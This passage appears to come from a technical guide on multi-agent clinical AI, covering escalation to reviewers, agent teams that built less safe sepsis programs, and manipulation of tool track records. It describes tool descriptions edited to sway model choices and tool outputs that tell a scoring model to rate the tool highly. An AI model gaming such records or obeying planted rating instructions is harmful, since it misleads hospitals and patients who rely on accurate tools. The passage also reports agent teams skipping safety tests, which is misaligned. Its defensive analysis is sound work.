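The cost calculation assumes that a person is available for every case above the threshold. With the fallible person in the running example, the best policy escalates 260 of every 1,000 X-rays. If the person has time for only 110, the orchestrator should send those with the largest expected saving. Escalation reduces the expected cost by 41 per case when B and C oppose A, but by only 8 when A and C oppose B. The limit of 110 raises the average cost per X-ray from 4.1 to 5.3. Mozannar and Sontag describe a related approach called selective classification, which limits the share of rejected cases instead of assigning a cost to each.

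A more serious problem is rubber-stamping, where a reviewer approves the agent's suggestion without examining the case. Suppose the reviewer does this half the time and is right 97% of the time otherwise. Escalating the conflict in the running example then costs 31 on average instead of 8, because the reviewer approves half of the agent's near-random answers unexamined. The threshold for accepting falls from 0.92 to 0.87, since this reviewer catches fewer of the agent's errors. A hospital could estimate the rate of rubber-stamping by occasionally giving reviewers old cases in which the agent's suggestion is known to be wrong.

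Approving answers without reading them can also reduce future escalations. HetMedAgent raises its threshold by 0.001 each time a clinician approves an escalated answer and lowers it by 0.001 each time a clinician changes one. A clinician who approved 100 answers unread would move the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, so the system would escalate fewer cases and give the clinician fewer chances to catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested the rule only with correct answers in place of clinicians' decisions, so their tests could not show this problem.

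Even with careful reviewers, the rule's threshold settles only when clinicians change about half of the escalated answers. But if an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 5, a case with a 10% chance of error is well worth escalating, and clinicians would approve nine out of ten such answers. A hospital that followed the rule would gradually stop reviewing these cases.

A good escalation message makes careful review easier. In the headache diagnosis system that Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis*, the final output lists each specialist's yes or no, the evidence it found in the patient's notes, its reasoning and a log of every call. They did not test how doctors use it, and a busy radiologist probably needs something shorter at the top. For the running example, the message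 could read:

"Does X-ray 4417 show pneumonia? Classifier A, which is correct on 90% of similar X-rays, classified it as positive. Classifiers B and C, which are correct on 80% and 70%, classified it as negative. Together, these results make the two answers about equally likely. No report has gone out."

The radiologist can see from this what needs deciding, why the case needs a person and what the agent has already done. It leaves out a recommended answer, so the radiologist can't approve one without reading it. The full outputs and the log can follow for anyone who wants them.

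### Checks inside a team of agents

Another agent can review cases far more cheaply than a person, but adding agents may reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Both were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a sensitivity of at least 95% and an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

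Teams of agents built programs that were less safe than those built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, average sensitivity was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's result on one task does not predict how its teams will behave on another.

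Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they discovered this. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and the labels for these behaviours came from a language model that knew how each run had ended. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender task.

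Adding reviews by separate agents, the other programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions focused on safety. Requiring programmers to escalate every safety concern to the manager also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. An escalation rule has no effect if nobody runs the test that would reveal the problem.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished program and had permission to change any part of it. A chest X-ray system could copy this by making one agent responsible for the final report and giving it access to every tool's output and the authority to stop the report. The experiments used only Claude models, and none of the teams had a person to escalate to.

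## Tools that manipulate their track record

When agents choose tools by their track records, suppliers have a financial incentive to improve those records, since they may earn a fee for every call. A supplier can make its tool more accurate or manipulate the record, which may be much cheaper. The methods described so far don't account for manipulation because they treat a tool's errors as accidents. The risk is greatest in open marketplaces, where anyone can list a tool, and lower for a hospital that runs six known models on its own computers.

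### How a good record can tempt a supplier

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a supplier that can either serve customers honestly or take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a worse reputation. Suppose it handles a volume v, earns a fee f on each dollar, can take a share θ, and pays κ to re-enter the market. Leaving aside the cost of good service, its immediate payoffs are:

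- honest service: f × v
- cheating: θ × v − κ

Suppose a supplier earns a 5% fee for honest service, can take 60% of a month's business by cheating, and must then spend $1,000 to re-enter the market. At $1,000 of business a month, cheating loses $400. At $10,000 a month, it brings in $5,000 at once, compared with $500 for a month of honest service. Cheating would then be more profitable if the supplier could win back its old business in under nine months, even with no income in between. A better record attracts more customers, which increases both the income from honest service and the amount the supplier can take by cheating.

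A supplier gains less from cheating if it has to put down a deposit that it forfeits when it cheats. In this example, a deposit of $5,000, half the monthly volume, reduces the gain from $5,000 to zero. But if tying up that money costs 1% a month, an honest supplier loses $50 of its $500 fee.

A supplier of specialist models could win agents' trust with an accurate model, then switch to a cheaper, less accurate one while charging the same price. Customers might not notice for a long time because the extra errors would be silent.

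### Four old problems with reputation

Research on online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks has identified four main ways to exploit a reputation system.

A tool can build a good reputation and then exploit it, possibly more than once. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this oscillation. A record that doesn't discount older results is especially vulnerable because it is slow to reflect a change in behavior. Discounting makes the record fall faster, but it also lets the record recover quickly. With a discount factor of 0.95, if a tool gives two wrong answers after a long perfect run, ten correct answers bring its record back above 0.90.

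A supplier with a bad record can also return under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. With a uniform prior, a tool that got 3 of 10 answers right has an estimated reliability of 0.33, while a new tool starts at 0.50. An exploration bonus of one standard deviation, meant to give new tools a fair chance, increases the advantage of renaming because it raises the old tool's score to 0.46 and the new tool's to 0.79.

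*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention that removes this reward, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. The paper proves that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one in a model where many players meet at random, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. For a tool, the dues could be a low starting estimate or a period of unpaid tests, which honest newcomers would also have to accept.

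The third problem is false feedback, which includes praise for one's own service and unfair criticism of competitors. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ratings under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and their reputations on public blockchains. Some reviewers rated the same agent repeatedly, and others went from agent to agent giving the same scores. After the researchers removed the ratings they had flagged as suspicious, many agents had none left. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a median cost of between $0.0027 and $0.055 for pushing an agent's ERC-8004 score past a trust threshold.

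Finally, several suppliers can collude, or one supplier can pose as several. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and uses them to vouch for itself. The reputation system counts the endorsements but cannot detect that they come from one source.

Collusion is particularly damaging when a developer estimates reliability from agreement between tools. Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time, and a supplier lists another classifier, which is right 70% of the time, under two names. The two copies always agree, and each agrees with A on 66% of X-rays. The three-tool formula from the section on scoring then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for each copy and 66% for A.

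Defences that resist individual attacks can fail when an attacker combines them. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) tested TRAVOS, a trust model that discounts the advice of dishonest raters. TRAVOS resisted attackers who changed their names and attackers who used many identities, but it failed completely against attackers who did both. Each false rater gave only one rating, so TRAVOS had too little history to discount that rater's advice.

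An accurate record helps only if agents use it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language models bought used cars in a simulated market where one dishonest party controlled up to nine of the 12 sellers. The dishonest sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores. When nine sellers were dishonest, they still received 10–17% of revenue. The buyers evidently avoided most of the bad offers, but *Agent Bazaar* reports that they did not use the score difference systematically.

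### Descriptions that attract calls

A supplier can also get agents to call a tool more often, before it has any track record, by editing its description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that were identical except for an edit to one's description. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original. When the edit claimed over 100,000 users, GPT-4.1's two figures add up to more than 100% because a model could call both tools.

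| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, to call whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Example of use | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| Several edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

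In a wider test, all ten models were more likely to choose a tool when it was described as the most effective, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most sensitive to this claim. All ten models are now old. The two tools did exactly the same job, so the preference did users no harm in this experiment, which does not show how often a model would choose a worse tool with a better description.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied real tools with their existing descriptions. They gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, and 100 questions per group. Between 25% and 37% of each model's selections would have had to go to a different service for the choices to be evenly spread. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the question. Promotional wording had little consistent effect,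 which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues. The results probably differ because existing descriptions vary in many ways at once and rarely contain such blunt claims, whereas Faghih and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

A model's training text can also affect which service it selects. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one service, that service's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

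One proposed remedy is to have a small model list the tools that can do the task and then pick one at random. Of the tools it listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable tools. Random choice also ignores reliability. A developer could keep the small model's list and use track records to choose from it, with occasional random picks to keep the records current.

Some systems let the supplier's text affect a tool's track record. In RATED (Chen and Liao), a longer description raises a tool's starting score, though the effect on the final ranking is small. Wording that matches more queries would help a supplier far more, because the ranking gives most of the weight to the match between query and description.

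A record in the agent's own memory has a similar weakness. In EATS, the model that reads a tool's output also scores it, and the program later adds that score to the context for similar questions. An output that praises the tool or tells the model to rate it highly might therefore raise the score and influence later cases. A web page the agent reads during the task could do the same.

### What registries of MCP servers guarantee

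Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents reliable information about each tool's past behaviour, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. The official catalogue for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the MCP Registry, does not provide this information. It verifies that a publisher owns the name it uses, but leaves security scans of the code to others and ratings to marketplaces built on top of it. Its policy is to remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and users are told to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

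A tool can also change under a verified name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of the changes among the 40.6% were probably rewritten descriptions, and Kraishan expects most of the moves were routine. But neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so it cannot show when a tool's function changes.

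Kraishan also searched for instructions hidden in tool descriptions and found none. The search used fixed text patterns, which would miss disguised instructions, and it covered only definitions a program could extract from public source code. It did not examine what the tools return.

Two proposals would add stronger checks:

- Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, has each server publish a signed clearance, which the agent's software verifies before any call. The software then blocks every tool that is not on an approved list and records each decision in a log that reveals tampering. Metere works for the company that makes the agent for which he designed the scheme.
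- *SMCP* (2026) proposes a registry that gives every agent, server and resource an identity code. It would record who operates each server and keep a verified description of it as a baseline for later comparison.

Both would make it harder to swap one server for another unnoticed. Neither measures how often a tool's answers are correct, so an inaccurate X-ray classifier could pass every check.

### Defences and their costs

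Tying each record to a verified supplier makes it harder for a supplier to escape a bad record or pose as several suppliers. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) recommends linking each account to a unique real-world identity. This reduces privacy, and *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends the method only where privacy is not a key requirement. Identity checks may also exclude small developers who cannot easily prove who they are.

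A tool's track record also has to be tied to a specific version of the tool. Kraishan recommends that an agent's software store each server's host and a fingerprint of its code, and alert the user when either changes. This works well for code on the user's own machine, but a remote supplier can replace the model behind an unchanged address. Blankenstein and colleagues encountered this by accident when DeepSeek updated its model between their test runs and the results became inconsistent. A strict version rule also has a drawback, since every update leaves less evidence about the tool.

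Ratings can also come from payments, which are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. It rated each provider by its payment links to providers that the buyer already trusted, so even many fake accounts without such links would have little effect on the rating. In simulations, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the affected buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method. But a payment does not prove that the answer was correct, because a buyer who has not noticed an error will keep paying.

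Audits with known answers measure accuracy directly. The harness adds old X-rays whose diagnoses have been confirmed to the ordinary requests and scores the tool's answers on them. If the tool's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs roughly 70 audit cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If one call in 20 is an audit, collecting those cases takes about 1,400 calls.

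The audit fails if the supplier can recognise the test cases, so the hospital cannot take them from public datasets and should not reuse them often. It can avoid the problem by choosing real cases at random after the tool has answered and having an expert score them. Nothing distinguishes these cases from the rest when the tool is called, but scoring them takes the expert's time.

Limiting what a tool may do, even with a perfect record, reduces what it can gain by cheating. In the example based on Gatta and colleagues' model, a supplier that never handled more than $1,600 at a time could take at most $960, less than the $1,000 cost of re-entry. *AgentValve* similarly gives every trust relationship a finite capacity that concurrent payments must share. A hospital could require a second check before any major treatment, however good the tool's record. Suppose an error is a loss of 100, an escalation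 is a loss of 5, and the reviewer is always right. For an honest tool that is right 99% of the time, the second check raises the average loss from 1 to 5 per case.

Making trust fall faster than it rises counters oscillation. If each wrong answer counts as five, the estimate for a tool with 200 correct answers falls below 0.90 after five errors instead of 22. But this also penalises honest tools. Classifier A, which is 90% accurate, would settle at an estimate of about 0.64, and B, which is 80% accurate, at about 0.44. In a weighted vote, an estimate below 0.50 turns a tool's "yes" into evidence for "no". The harness should therefore use the ordinary estimate for voting and the stricter one only to decide when to suspend a tool. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) warns that strict systems can also shut out honest participants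 after a temporary network fault.

The track record should be in storage that neither the tools nor the orchestrator can write to. The harness can add scores from audits and experts, and the orchestrator can read the result. This prevents a tool's output from editing the record, but it also means giving up the notes that systems such as ToolMem write for themselves, or having someone review them first. Central storage also makes a successful attack more damaging than an attack on one part of a distributed system, as Hoffman and colleagues point out. A tamper-evident log can reveal altered entries, but not scores that were false when they were recorded.

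### When a tool can recognise high stakes

Even with these defences, a supplier's good conduct when the stakes are low is not strong evidence of how it will behave when they are high. Suppose 1% of suppliers would cheat only when the stakes are high and are otherwise as accurate as the rest. Both kinds of supplier are equally likely to give 10,000 correct answers in low-stakes cases, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a supplier with this record would cheat when the stakes are high is still 1%. In Gatta and colleagues' model, suppliers also gain least from cheating on small jobs, so they have good reason to be honest on those jobs and build up a record.

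The supplier may also treat customers differently. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) describes discriminatory attacks, in which a participant serves its own circle well and others badly. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a tool for the same number of cases. If the tool is right 95% of the time for 95 hospitals and 60% of the time for the other five, its accuracy in the shared record is still about 93%. Each hospital therefore needs some scores from its own cases.

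A hospital can make it harder for a tool to recognise high-stakes cases by leaving out the patient's name, the department and the planned treatment. But the tool may need the patient's age and symptoms to read the X-ray correctly, and the image can show that a case is serious. Scoring the tool on more high-stakes cases gives better evidence, though such cases may be rare. With a uniform prior, 20 correct answers out of 20 give an estimated reliability of 0.95, but a supplier waiting to exploit one exceptionally valuable case could have the same record. For such a case, the hospital needs a second opinion from a person or an independent supplier's tool.
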